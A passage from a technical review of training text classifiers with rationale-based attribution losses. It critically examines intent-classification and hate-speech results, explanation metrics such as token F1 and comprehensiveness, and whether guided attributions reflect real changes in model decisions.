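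Without such a comparison, a complicated method may get credit for an effect that a simple one would also have produced. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) makes this argument about images: if retraining only the final layer on more balanced data improves results on the rare classes, the improvement should be attributed to that step. For intents, the most useful design would compare ordinary training, class weights, joint training, and joint training with class weights. The last combination is promising because the two methods address different problems. Class weights make the six meal requests count for more, but a network can fit those requests by memorising the city names in them, which rationales could discourage.

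### Toxic words and small training sets

The older evidence that an attribution loss helps with scarce data comes from an experiment by Liu and Avci, who set an attribution target of 1 for words on a list of toxic terms and trained their CNN on fractions of the Wikipedia comments. One percent of the training set is about 957 comments, of which roughly 93 would be toxic.

They report that joint training beat ordinary training by a big margin with 1% and 5% of the data, and that the advantage shrank as they added more. They show the accuracies only in a graph. About 90% of the comments are harmless and the same network reached only 95.5% accuracy with all the data, so the gain was at most about five points, unless ordinary training did worse than always answering "harmless".

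The attributions help explain why the benefit faded. With 5% of the data, the word "hell" had an average attribution of about 0.00 after ordinary training and 0.67 after joint training. With 10%, ordinary training alone raised it to 0.08, and another common swear word reached 0.28. The network was beginning to learn from the labels what it would otherwise have learned from the list. With 1% of the data, joint training raised the attributions of the five reported words to only between 0.04 and 0.14, far below the target of 1. Yet Liu and Avci describe the accuracy gain as large at this size too, so even a small increase in the attributions of the right words may be enough to help.

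Liu and Avci also tested a rule that called a comment toxic whenever it contained a listed word. Both versions of the network did worse than this rule with the smallest training sets and better with more data. The experiment shows that joint training can transfer part of a good word list to a network, but a developer with 957 comments and such a list would have done better to use the list directly. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya's rationales can't be used this way, because their rules pick out words without identifying which intent they indicate.

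The way Liu and Avci chose lambda may have made the scarce-data setting look easier than it is. They tuned it on the development set, using the network trained on 1% of the data. If they used the full development set of 32,128 labelled comments, it was more than 30 times the size of the training set. Someone with that many labelled comments would use most of them for training.

### Class-aware rationales and five examples per class

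The more recent *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* fine-tunes RoBERTa on three intent classification datasets: HWU64 (64 intents from everyday domains such as alarms and cooking), Banking77 (77 banking intents) and Clinc150 (150 intents from ten domains). In the 5-shot setting, each intent has only five training examples, so the training sets contain 320, 385 and 750 requests, respectively.

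Their new source of rationales is a language model that knows which classes it has to choose between. The procedure for each training request is as follows:

1. A program writes a prompt with the task instructions, the full list of intents and the request.
2. It makes 100 copies of the request and masks randomly chosen words in each, usually between two words and about half of them.
3. For every copy, it obtains the probability that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, assigns to the correct intent.
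4. It converts each probability $p$ into a score $z = -1/\log p$, which rises with the probability.
5. It finds the word scores that best predict $z$ from the words left in each copy.

The last step is a regression. If $m_i$ is a list with a 1 for each word kept in copy $i$ and a 0 for each masked word, the word scores $\alpha$ minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{100} (z_i - \alpha^{\mathsf T} m_i)^2 + 0.1\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2$$

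The second term keeps the scores from becoming very large when the copies contain too little information to separate two words. Finding the scores means solving only one system of linear equations per request, so nearly all the computation goes into the 100 queries.

For the request "check my alarm", the list of intents includes both "set alarm" and "query alarm". In a copy of the request without "check", the remaining words fit both intents, and the probability of "query alarm" might fall from 0.8 to 0.4. The score $z$ then falls from 4.5 to 1.1, so "check" gets a high word score. Without the list, the language model is less likely to distinguish the two intents, and "alarm" is likely to get the highest word score.

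The researchers chose the conversion in step 4 because the probability of an intent name several tokens long can be extremely small. As a side effect, the conversion magnifies differences between probabilities near 1. Raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.5 adds about 1 to $z$, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90. When the language model is nearly certain of the answer, the word scores will therefore mostly reflect small differences between copies that it already classifies correctly.

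The hybrid version combines these scores with two others: LIME scores from the same language model without the list of intents, and integrated gradients from a RoBERTa model already trained on the same examples. The researchers normalise all three and take either their mean or their maximum for each word. They then train a new RoBERTa model with a squared attribution loss and a weight of 1. The accuracies, in percent, were:

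| Source of rationales | HWU64, 5-shot | Banking77, 5-shot | Clinc150, 5-shot | Banking77, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.56 | 74.04 | 87.99 | 92.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 77.04 | 79.09 | 89.58 | 93.02 |
| LIME | 77.13 | 78.50 | 89.24 | 92.82 |
| Class-aware scores | 76.57 | 78.83 | 89.20 | 93.41 |
| Hybrid of all three | 79.09 | 78.63 | 89.69 | 93.51 |

On Banking77, the hybrid gained 4.59 points with five examples per class and 0.88 points with all the data. This fits the idea that rationales matter most when examples are few, but the difference is much smaller when measured as the share of errors removed. The hybrid removed 18% of the errors with five examples per class and 12% with all the data.

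All the guided models beat ordinary training in all four columns, and this consistency is encouraging. However, the researchers report no repeated runs, and every comparison within a column uses the same ordinary model. If that model scored low by chance, all the guided models would look good by comparison. Results with five examples per class also depend on which five the researchers draw, which is why Melamud and colleagues repeated their experiments 30 times with new samples.

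The results give little evidence that better rationales produce better classifiers. On 5-shot Banking77, the highest accuracy came from training with rationales from integrated gradients alone. These rationales came from a model trained on the same 385 requests, so they added no outside knowledge about banking or about which words matter. They may have helped by making training more stable or by reinforcing patterns that the first model had found. The hybrid's lead on HWU64 also depends on how the researchers combined the scores. Its accuracy was 79.09% with the maximum but 77.41% with the mean, which is hardly better than LIME alone. They chose between the two on validation data, which is legitimate, but such a large difference suggests that the ranking of the methods is unstable.

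The researchers also measured the explanations. They removed the highlighted words from each request and recorded how much of the original probability was lost, a measure called comprehensiveness. They then kept only the highlighted words and again recorded the loss, which is called sufficiency and should be low. The hybrid improved both measures everywhere:

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, none → hybrid | Sufficiency, none → hybrid |
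|---|---|---|
| HWU64, 5-shot | 65.52 → 69.17 | 34.97 → 30.66 |
| Banking77, 5-shot | 67.06 → 73.97 | 38.30 → 31.57 |
| Clinc150, 5-shot | 65.38 → 70.59 | 30.91 → 25.53 |
| Banking77, all data | 56.73 → 68.21 | 35.87 → 23.98 |

These scores are percentages of the original probability, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.3 counts as 67. The more common version of the measure doesn't divide by the original probability and would give 0.6. The scores here are therefore not directly comparable with those that Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya report. The researchers don't specify how many words they removed or kept.

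### Keywords that several classes share

Intents that share keywords, such as setting and checking an alarm, are hard to tell apart. In *Dynamic Label Name Refinement for Few-Shot Dialogue Intent Classification*, Park, Baek and colleagues (2025) name overlap in meaning between intents as one of the main difficulties of the task. According to the hybrid study, rationales that mark shared keywords can increase the confusion.

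The evidence for this warning is the overlap in top LIME words between the Banking77 classes that an ordinarily trained model confuses. This shows that LIME highlights words that don't separate the difficult classes, but not that training on those words increases the confusion. The accuracy results suggest the opposite. LIME rationales raised 5-shot accuracy on Banking77 from 74.04% to 78.50%, only 0.33 points below the result with class-aware rationales, and did slightly better than class-aware rationales on the other two datasets. Some pairs of classes may still have become harder to separate, but the study gives no results by pair for the LIME-trained model.

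Another test used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to alter each test request by adding keywords from a similar class or replacing the original keywords with them. With all the Banking77 training data, ordinary training reached 70.29% on these requests, LIME 75.85%, class-aware scores 78.20% and the hybrid 84.97%. In the 5-shot setting, the hybrid gained 8.3 points on HWU64, 4.2 on Banking77 and 3.0 on Clinc150. So even the LIME rationales made the classifier harder to mislead with another class's keywords, and adding the other sources helped further.

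The test may have favoured the researchers' method, because they chose the misleading keywords using their own class-aware scores, which also served as training targets. The instructions for replacing keywords also call for a text that a classifier would assign to the new class, so some of these texts may really belong to that class. The researchers don't make clear which label they count as correct.

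BERT's results on ATIS show signs of the same problem. It missed ten capacity requests and wrongly predicted "quantity" nine times, perhaps because both classes contain questions that begin with "how many". The grammar rules could help here, because in "How many passengers can the plane carry?" they would mark "passengers", "plane" and "carry" but not "many". It is less clear whether they would help with ground fare, which has three misses, while ground service has three false alarms. In the ground-fare example "what price is a limousine service to New York's La Guardian", the rules would mark "price", "limousine" and "service" under a plausible parse. Only "price" distinguishes the request from ground service, but the attribution loss gives all three words the same target.

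### A rare class among common ones

None of the scarce-data experiments reproduces the class imbalance in ATIS, which has six meal requests and 3,666 flight requests. Liu and Avci reduced the whole dataset, so the balance between toxic and harmless comments stayed roughly the same. The 5-shot experiments gave every intent the same number of examples. Henning and colleagues treat learning from few examples as a separate research area closely related to class imbalance.

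When every class has five examples, a classifier that finds no useful words minimises its loss by giving every class the same probability. On ATIS, it would instead give each class a probability close to its frequency, so the flight logit would be higher than the meal logit by $\log(3666/6)$, or about 6.4. Even a classifier that treats "meal" as important can then predict flight for a meal query, if the word's effect on the logits is too small to overcome this difference.

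The attribution loss doesn't correct the imbalance by itself, because flight requests have rationales too. The six meal requests account for the same tiny share of the attribution terms as of the cross-entropy terms. Adding the attribution loss could even reduce their influence. Once the network gives the correct label of a flight request a probability of 0.99, the request's cross-entropy is only 0.01, compared with 3.0 for a meal request whose correct label has a probability of 0.05. Training with cross-entropy alone therefore concentrates increasingly on the network's mistakes. But a flight request's attribution loss can stay large even when the predicted label is right, so thousands of flight requests can keep influencing training.

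Rationales for common classes might also make a rare class harder to recognize. In a request to show flights that serve a meal, the grammar rules would leave "meal" unmarked, so its attribution target would be 0. A network that can use context could learn to treat the word differently in flight requests and in the rare class. With only six examples of the rare class, it might instead learn to give "meal" little weight everywhere.

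An experiment on SNIPS could separate the two situations, since SNIPS already has silver rationales and 100 test requests per intent. Researchers could cut one intent to six training examples, leave the other six intents complete, and repeat this for each intent in turn. In a second condition, they would cut all seven intents to six examples each. If joint training helps mainly by identifying the important words when data are scarce, it should improve recall in both conditions. If it can't overcome the advantage of the common classes, it should improve recall only in the second. With 100 test requests, a recall of 33% would have a confidence interval of about 24% to 43%, compared with 4% to 78% for the meal class in ATIS.

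## What joint training does to explanation scores

Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya used four scores to measure whether a network's attributions had moved towards the rationales, which accuracy can't show because it depends only on the labels. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) defined these scores in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales. Token F1 and IOU F1 measure plausibility. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are meant to measure faithfulness by recording how the prediction changes when words are removed.

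### The four scores for one request

All four scores use the five words with the highest attributions. In the earlier meal request, "What are my meal options on airlines from Boston to Denver", the grammar rules mark "meal options". Suppose the top five words are "meal", "options", "airlines", "Boston" and "Denver".

Token F1 combines precision (the share of selected words that are marked) with recall (the share of marked words that are selected). If $E$ is the set of selected words and $R$ the set of marked words, it is

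$$\text{Token F1} = \frac{2\,|E \cap R|}{|E| + |R|}$$

Both marked words are among the five, so the score is $4/7$, or 0.57. The top five here are the words left after removing stopwords, so a program that uses no information about intents could get the same score.

IOU F1 compares spans, which are runs of neighbouring words. The overlap of two spans $A$ and $B$ is their intersection over union:

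$$\text{IOU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A selected span counts as a match if its IOU with a marked span is above 0.5. The five words form four spans, because only "meal" and "options" are neighbours. One of the four matches, so precision is 0.25, recall is 1 and IOU F1 is 0.40. If the top five words had been "are my meal options on", token F1 would still be 0.57, but IOU F1 would be 0, because the words form one span whose IOU with "meal options" is 0.4. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) uses a variant that averages the best overlaps instead of applying a threshold, which would also give this second selection 0.40.

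The other two scores use the probability $p$ of the class that the network predicts for the full text $x$:

$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus E), \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = p(x) - p(E)$$

Suppose the network gives the meal class a probability of 0.90 for the full request, 0.25 for the leftover words "What are my on from to", and 0.85 for the five selected words alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.65 and sufficiency 0.05. Sufficiency is negative when the network gives the class a higher probability for the selected words than for the whole text. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* gives an example from a film review, in which a network scores "the greatest family-oriented" as more positive on its own than in its sentence.

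### Results with integrated gradients

Each cell shows the score with ordinary training, then with joint training:

| Dataset | Model | Token F1 | IOU F1 | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | CNN | 0.232 → 0.261 | 0.06 → 0.06 | 0.38 → 0.34 | −0.068 → −0.34 |
| ATIS | LSTM | 0.234 → 0.266 | 0.07 → 0.08 | 0.42 → 0.45 | 0.001 → −0.03 |
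| ATIS | BERT | 0.315 → 0.346 | 0.11 → 0.12 | 0.49 → 0.45 | 0.11 → 0.06 |
| ATIS | RoBERTa | 0.323 → 0.354 | 0.11 → 0.12 | 0.49 → 0.44 | 0.15 → 0.09 |
| ATIS | GPT-2 | 0.234 → 0.267 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 0.43 → 0.46 | 0.003 → −0.06 |
| SNIPS | CNN | 0.342 → 0.366 | 0.14 → 0.14 | 0.58 → 0.52 | −0.075 → −0.022 |
| SNIPS | LSTM | 0.347 → 0.349 | 0.14 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.52 | 0.004 → 0.001 |
| SNIPS | BERT | 0.412 → 0.432 | 0.17 → 0.17 | 0.68 → 0.63 | 0.008 → 0.004 |
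| SNIPS | RoBERTa | 0.413 → 0.426 | 0.17 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.63 | 0.01 → 0.008 |
| SNIPS | GPT-2 | 0.402 → 0.433 | 0.17 → 0.18 | 0.69 → 0.68 | 0.007 → 0.001 |

Token F1 rises in all ten comparisons, and also when the scores come from LIME. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya report a gain of 3-4% for both datasets. That is about right for ATIS, but on SNIPS the gains range from 0.002 to 0.031 and average 0.018.

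These gains are small when converted into words. The average rationale has 4.2 words, so BERT's ATIS score of 0.315 means that about 1.45 of its top five words are marked. Joint training raises this to about 1.59, or one more marked word in every seven requests.

IOU F1 stays the same in four comparisons, rises by 0.01 in five, and rises by 0.03 for GPT-2 on ATIS. The scores are so low partly because many words marked in the rationales stand alone, like "need" and "fly" in "I need to fly from Atlanta to Denver". To match a one-word span, the network has to select that word and neither of its neighbours, because a two-word span has an IOU of only 0.5, which doesn't count as a match. If the network picked five of 11 words at random, it would do this for a given word in the middle of a request only about 15% of the time.

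The two faithfulness scores mostly move in opposite directions. Sufficiency improves in nine comparisons, although the four improvements on SNIPS are all 0.006 or less. Comprehensiveness gets worse in eight.

### Why removing the top words can matter less

Both faithfulness scores depend partly on how confident the network is about the full request. If that confidence falls by 0.05 and nothing else changes, comprehensiveness and sufficiency both fall by 0.05, which makes comprehensiveness look worse and sufficiency look better. Something close to this happened to BERT and RoBERTa on ATIS. Comprehensiveness can therefore fall even if the attributions now point to better words, whose removal should do more damage.

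Subtracting one score from the other removes the effect:

$$\text{Comprehensiveness} - \text{Sufficiency} = p(E) - p(x \setminus E)$$

The score measures how much more the selected words support the prediction than the other words do. With joint training, the score on ATIS barely changes for BERT (0.38 to 0.39) and RoBERTa (0.34 to 0.35) and rises more for the other three models. On SNIPS it falls for all five, for example from 0.67 to 0.63 for BERT. Joint training may therefore have made the selected words somewhat more important to the prediction on ATIS, but it made them less important on SNIPS.

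Lower confidence is especially likely for the CNN on ATIS. A sufficiency of −0.34 is possible only if its average confidence in its answers is at most 0.66, yet 86% of them are correct.

Agreement can also rise in other ways while comprehensiveness falls. Suppose a network recognises flight requests mainly from the pattern "from Atlanta to Denver". With ordinary training, its top five words might be "fly" and the four words of the route. If joint training replaces the "to" before "Denver" with "need" in that list, token F1 doubles from 0.29 to 0.57. But removing the new top five words leaves that "to" in the text, so the network may keep more of its confidence. The attributions would then be more plausible but less faithful.

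The network might also start to rely on more words, which can lower its comprehensiveness score even when its explanations are just as accurate. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Normalized AOPC* with two toy models that each compute a weighted sum of four inputs. The first uses weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second uses 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both give an output of 1 when all inputs are 1, and the weights themselves are perfectly faithful attributions. Removing the input with the largest weight lowers the first model's output by 0.4 and the second's by 0.7. Averaged over removing one, two, three and four inputs, comprehensiveness is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the first spreads its reliance more widely.

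Edin and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't compare these scores between models without adjusting for the lowest and highest values each model can reach. On one dataset, the highest reachable value averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. The warning applies to the table above because ordinary and joint training produce different models. For short requests, the adjustment would take little compute. There are only 462 ways to choose five words out of 11, so a program could try them all and report where the network's top five falls between the worst choice and the best.

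Removing words also creates text unlike anything in the training data. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* warns that such fragments can make models behave irregularly. Given "What are my on from to", a classifier trained on ATIS may predict flight, the most common class. For a flight request, the prediction would then stay the same whichever words the program removed. This could be one reason comprehensiveness is lower on ATIS than on SNIPS.

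Sufficiency has a similar weakness on SNIPS. Five words are more than half of an average request, so almost any selection might preserve the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues instead select as many words as the average human rationale contains in each dataset. They also report scores for randomly ranked words as a reference point. On e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, attention weights did worse than random rankings, with a sufficiency of 0.583 compared with 0.487 (lower is better).

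Plausibility and faithfulness also diverge elsewhere in their results. For one network trained on film reviews, attention weights agreed better with human rationales than LIME did, but removing the words that LIME ranked highest did more damage. Still, joint training doesn't always lower comprehensiveness, which rose on Banking77 with the hybrid rationales.

### How five random words would score

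The highest possible token F1 is below 1 for most requests, because five selected words can't exactly match a shorter rationale. A score of 0.35 is therefore closer to the maximum than it appears. With $k$ marked words, and $k$ no greater than 5, the maximum is $2k/(5+k)$. This is about 0.91 for an average ATIS rationale of 4.2 words and 0.81 for an average SNIPS rationale of 3.4 words.

Chance provides a lower reference point. If a request has $n$ words, a random selection of five contains $5k/n$ marked words on average, and the expected score is

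$$\frac{2 \times 5k/n}{5+k} = \frac{10k}{n(5+k)}$$

Requests average 11.28 words in ATIS and 9.15 in SNIPS (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2019, *CM-Net*), so five random words should score about 0.40 and 0.44 respectively. The ATIS test requests are a little shorter, averaging 10.30 tokens (Constantin, Niehues and Waibel, 2019, *Incremental processing of noisy user utterances in the spoken language understanding task*). Using this average would raise the ATIS score to 0.44.

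| Dataset | Highest possible | Five random words | Ordinary training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | 0.91 | 0.40 to 0.44 | 0.232 to 0.323 | 0.261 to 0.354 |
| SNIPS | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.342 to 0.413 | 0.349 to 0.433 |

All 20 published scores are below chance. The chance estimate uses average lengths, so it isn't exact, but the gap on ATIS is too large for that alone to explain. The average ATIS request would need about 14.5 words for random selection to score as low as BERT's 0.315.

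The rationales may be shorter than reported. The worked ATIS examples have only two or three marked words. If the average were 2.5 words, random selection would score about 0.30, so BERT would be slightly above chance, but the CNN, at 0.232, would still be below it.

The program may also have ranked items other than whole words from the request. BERT adds a marker at each end of the text and splits rare words into pieces. If the two markers compete for the top five places, the chance score on ATIS falls to about 0.34. Pieces of a single name could also take several places. The CNN and LSTM usually work with whole words, but their inputs here have 80 positions, about 69 of which are padding for an average ATIS request. Padding can receive an attribution if its embedding differs from the baseline. If padding took two of the five places and random words took the other three, the score would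 be about 0.24, close to what the CNN and LSTM got with ordinary training.

The attribution loss has a target of 0 for every unmarked position. If these positions include padding, joint training could raise token F1 just by pushing padding out of the top five, without changing how the network ranks the actual words.

The low scores could also accurately reflect which words the models rely on. "From", "to" and the names of cities are good clues to a flight request, but the rules exclude them from the rationale. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya report that on SNIPS the models focus on the names of films and actors when they should focus on words like "movies" and "theater". A network that relies on excluded words would score below chance even if the program ranked everything correctly.

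But they also say that the main predicate is among the top five words in 70-80% of requests, which is hard to reconcile with this. Random selection would include it in only about 44% of ATIS requests. If the predicate accounts for roughly 0.75 of BERT's 1.45 marked words, the other 3.2 words of an average rationale contribute only 0.7. These words, mostly nouns such as "flights", would then be selected at half the rate of chance, which would be strange for a classifier with 97% accuracy. The calculation assumes that the rules kept the predicate, which they don't if it is a stopword.

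The published description doesn't show which of these accounts is right, and several could be true at once. Until someone scores random words with the same code, the low values are weak evidence for the researchers' claim that good intent classifiers have poor explanations.

### The same rules as target and yardstick

Even with a perfect scale, token F1 would be a limited measure here, because the same grammar rules produce both the training rationales and the rationales that Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya use as ground truth in the test. The test requests are new, so a higher score shows that the network has learned something about which words the rules mark, beyond memorising examples. But it doesn't show that a person would find the explanations better.

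In the question about Charlotte airport, the rules seem to mark "airport" instead of "aircraft". An explanation that includes "airport" therefore gets a higher token F1 than an otherwise identical one with "aircraft" in its place, even though "aircraft" is the reason for the label.

Errors in the rule-made rationales used for scoring favour joint training, because the jointly trained network was trained on the same kind of error. They would do less harm if they affected all models equally. The extra word that joint training matches in every seven requests could sometimes be one the rules marked by mistake, such as "airport" or "Lufthansa". The same concern applies to the claim that BERT and RoBERTa make more human-like decisions than the CNN and LSTM, since the only evidence is closer agreement with the rules.

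Human rationales for a sample of test requests would remove the circularity, as the lawyer's marks did in Chalkidis and colleagues' study of court cases. Having several people annotate each request would also show how high a score is realistic. On e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority and found an average F1 of 0.80. On a dataset of common-sense questions, members of their team marked a sample, and their marks matched the existing rationales with an average F1 of 0.65. An explanation that scored 0.65 against one person's marks might therefore be about as good as another person's.

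Ratings could answer a slightly different question, as they have in stance detection. Raters would see a request, the predicted intent and an explanation from each version of the network, without knowing which was which, and choose the explanation that better justified the prediction. About 200 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting a 60-40 preference. Because joint training changes the top five so little, many pairs would probably be identical or nearly so, and the sample should consist of requests where the explanations differ. Unlike token F1, ratings could also give credit for "aircraft", or for a city name that people find relevant.

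### Accuracy and explanations measured together

Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) measured both with human rationales in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*. Their second loss, which doesn't use attributions, falls when the network gives the correct class a higher logit from the marked words alone than from random words in the same text. They wanted to change what the network relies on without training it to manipulate its explanations.

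They trained 30 versions of DistilBERT, a smaller BERT, on hate speech and normal posts from HateXplain, varying the weights of the two losses. They looked for versions that no other version beat on both losses. They scored plausibility by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which reflects how well LIME ranks marked words above unmarked ones across all cut-offs, rather than at an arbitrary cut-off of five words.

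For HateXplain, the changes from ordinary training to the version they chose were as follows. Resck and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, but here a negative change is an improvement, as in the rest of this section:

| Model | Accuracy, points | AUPRC, points | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | −0.80 | +1.11 | −0.25 | −0.03 |
| BERT-Mini | −0.84 | +2.46 | −0.40 | −0.05 |
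| Logistic regression on tf-idf | −9.35 | +6.96 | −0.13 | −0.10 |

They tested the same three models on film reviews and on tweets. AUPRC rose in all nine combinations, sufficiency improved in seven, and comprehensiveness fell in six. The pattern resembles the one on ATIS and SNIPS, even though here the rationales came from people and the loss was quite different. The improvement in sufficiency is unsurprising, because the networks' training included isolated rationales. Edin and colleagues list this study among eleven whose comparisons between models may be misleading.

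Accuracy fell in four combinations and rose in five, mostly by less than a point. A second loss can help on new texts if it reduces overfitting, even though it can't push the training cross-entropy below its minimum. The large fall for logistic regression shows that the trade-off can be steep for a simple model. The researchers chose these versions by eye from graphs of test results, so the balance would probably be a little worse on fresh data.

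They ran no separate human evaluation because they considered it redundant when the rationales already came from people. That is reasonable for measuring agreement with human annotations, but it doesn't show whether the explanations help anyone. The argument also doesn't apply to silver rationales, because people didn't annotate them.

*Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) presents HARL, a framework that combines cross-entropy with a squared attribution loss. It reports that this improves both accuracy and the plausibility of explanations, but the full text supports only the accuracy claim. On HateXplain, the classification F1 was 0.82 with ordinary training and 0.82 to 0.84 with the attribution loss, depending on the attribution method. On BullySent, a collection of posts that mix Hindi and English, F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.84–0.85. The study gives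 no explanation scores for the networks with ordinary training, so the scores with the attribution loss have no baseline.

On HateXplain, the best token F1 was 0.60 with attention, 0.44 with integrated gradients and 0.22 with LIME. Without scores for ordinary training, we can't tell whether these differences come from the joint training or from the attribution methods themselves.

The results for BullySent have a more basic problem. The study says that this dataset has no human rationales, yet it reports agreement with them, including a token F1 of 0.45 for LIME. An earlier paper on the same experiments, *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Qureshi, Khan and colleagues, 2026), says that BullySent does have word-level rationales. The paper's accuracies and explanation scores match the study's to two decimals, but it describes the attribution loss as KL divergence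 instead of squared error. Two different losses would hardly produce identical results, so at least one of the descriptions must be wrong. Like the study, the earlier paper has dashes in place of explanation scores for ordinary training. The researchers could have computed these scores by running the four attribution methods on the networks they had already trained.

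## Whether the model's decisions change or only its attributions

Joint training can make a network's attributions agree more with the rationales without changing which words the network depends on. For example, if the rationale marks "meal", a transformer can copy information about "airlines" into the position of "meal" in a lower layer. It can then satisfy a loss on top-layer attention by attending to that position, while still relying on "airlines".

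The usual check is to apply non-guided attribution methods, those not used in the loss, to the trained network. If the network depends more on "meal" after training, these methods should also give the word a higher score. If only the guided method's score rises, the network's decisions have probably changed little.

### The belief that better reasons bring better transfer

Many researchers inferred the change in decisions from performance instead. Joshi and colleagues trained classifiers on SST, a set of short film-review sentences, and tested them on SST and on texts from other sources (out-of-domain texts). With gradient times input as the guided method and absolute error as the distance, accuracy on SST hardly changed (94.2% without the attribution loss and 94.1% with it), but it rose from 90.7% to 92.0% on Amazon product reviews and from 89.8% to 95.5% on long film reviews. Ghasemi Madani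 and Minervini (2023) also reported out-of-domain gains in *REFER*, where they trained on human highlights and used a separate network to select the words. The natural explanation was that rationales direct a classifier to words that matter across datasets and away from the quirks of one dataset.

The sentiment gains are less certain than Joshi and colleagues report. They averaged three runs per method, and the ordinary classifier's standard deviation on the long reviews was 6.8 points. They describe the improvements from this combination as significant, but their published means and deviations give t-values of only 1.4 to 1.6 on the three out-of-domain sets, and significance with so few runs requires a t-value of nearly 3. Their result for natural language inference does pass this test. With squared error, a classifier trained on one inference dataset and tested on another improved from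 an F1 of 46.2 to 54.2.

They also used contrast sets, in which people edit a text slightly so that its label changes. This tests decisions directly, because a classifier has to label both versions correctly. On film reviews, the share of pairs with both labels correct rose from 73.9% to 81.5%. Accuracy on the unedited reviews also rose, from 88.4% to 91.1%, so part of the gain probably came from the classifier being better overall.

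### One network, six attribution methods

Ferreira and colleagues repeated the sentiment experiment with the same pretrained transformer, BigBird-RoBERTa, and 15 runs per method. They trained on 6,920 SST sentences, with rationales that a heuristic derived from the dataset's human annotations. They guided each classifier with one of three attribution methods (top-layer attention, attention rollout or gradient times input), then scored every classifier with all three and with two others, ALTI and DecompX.

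ALTI measures how much each token contributes to the output of each attention block and combines these contributions across layers much as rollout does. DecompX splits every token's representation into parts that come from different input tokens and follows these parts through the whole encoder, including the feed-forward networks that rollout and ALTI ignore. One version of DecompX stops at the final representation, and the other continues through the classification layer. When the researchers tested an ordinarily trained classifier by removing or keeping the top-scored words, ALTI and both versions of DecompX identified the influential words best.

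Agreement with the rationales is an AUC score here. It is the chance, in percent, that a random marked token scores higher than a random unmarked one, so 50 is what random scores would get. On the SST development set, with the guided method in bold, the results were:

| Training | Attention | Rollout | Gradient times input | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
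| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| Joint, attention | **78.6** | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 58.4 |
| Joint, rollout | 37.0 | **28.7** | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Joint, gradient times input | 44.6 | 27.6 | **53.8** | 61.7 | 57.6 | 58.0 |

Guiding attention raised the attention score by 43 points but did not change the DecompX score. Scores for each layer show that the guidance affected the top layer and barely affected the layers below. Someone who looked only at the attention score would have concluded that the classifier had learned to rely on the marked words.

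ALTI is a partial exception. Its rise of 5.5 points is nearly six standard errors, so variation between random seeds doesn't explain it, though the rise is small, as Ferreira and colleagues say. On 50 Yelp reviews they annotated with help from a language model, ALTI rose by only 1.2 points. The attention loss may have changed the flow of information slightly, but far less than the attention score suggests.

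Guidance by rollout or gradient times input failed in a different way. Joint training did not lower these attribution losses enough, so even the scores of the guided attribution methods barely improved. The score for gradient times input rose by only 3 points, whereas training on its attribution loss alone reached 84.3. Its loss ended at 0.432 in joint training, although 0.349 was attainable.

### Local and global methods

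Ferreira and colleagues explain the contrast by how much of the network each method covers. Top-layer attention is local, meaning it describes a single layer. The other methods are global, meaning they trace the output back to the words through all or most of the network.

The difference also affects training. If $a_l$ is the rollout score at layer $l$ and $h^l$ the layer's representations, rollout computes each score from the one below it, $a_l = \rho(h^l, h^{l-1}, a_{l-1})$. Its derivative with respect to the parameters $\theta$ is

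$$\frac{\partial a_l}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial \rho}{\partial h^l}\frac{\partial h^l}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial \rho}{\partial h^{l-1}}\frac{\partial h^{l-1}}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial \rho}{\partial a_{l-1}}\frac{\partial a_{l-1}}{\partial \theta}$$

Rollout includes the last term, but top-layer attention does not. This term also penalises the attention patterns of every lower layer, so the model can no longer lower the loss by copying "airlines" into the position of "meal". It has to change what happens throughout the network, which is more likely to interfere with classification.

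### Forcing the loss down

To find out what a network does when it really satisfies a global loss, Ferreira and colleagues turned the loss into a constraint:

$$\min_\theta L_{\text{cls}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{expl}}(\theta) \le b$$

Here $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the cross-entropy and $L_{\text{expl}}$ the attribution loss. They proceeded as follows:

1. They trained three classifiers on the attribution loss alone to see how low it could go.
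2. They set the bound $b$ close to that minimum. For rollout the bound on the development set was 0.031, about half of the 0.064 that joint training had reached.
3. They trained on both losses by Lagrangian relaxation, in which the weight on the attribution loss rises for as long as the loss exceeds its bound. In effect, lambda adjusts itself.
4. Among the saved versions of each network that came within 10% of the bound, they kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy.

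The constraint changed the agreement scores considerably:

| Training | Attention | Rollout | Gradient times input | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained, attention | **87.6** | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 57.6 |
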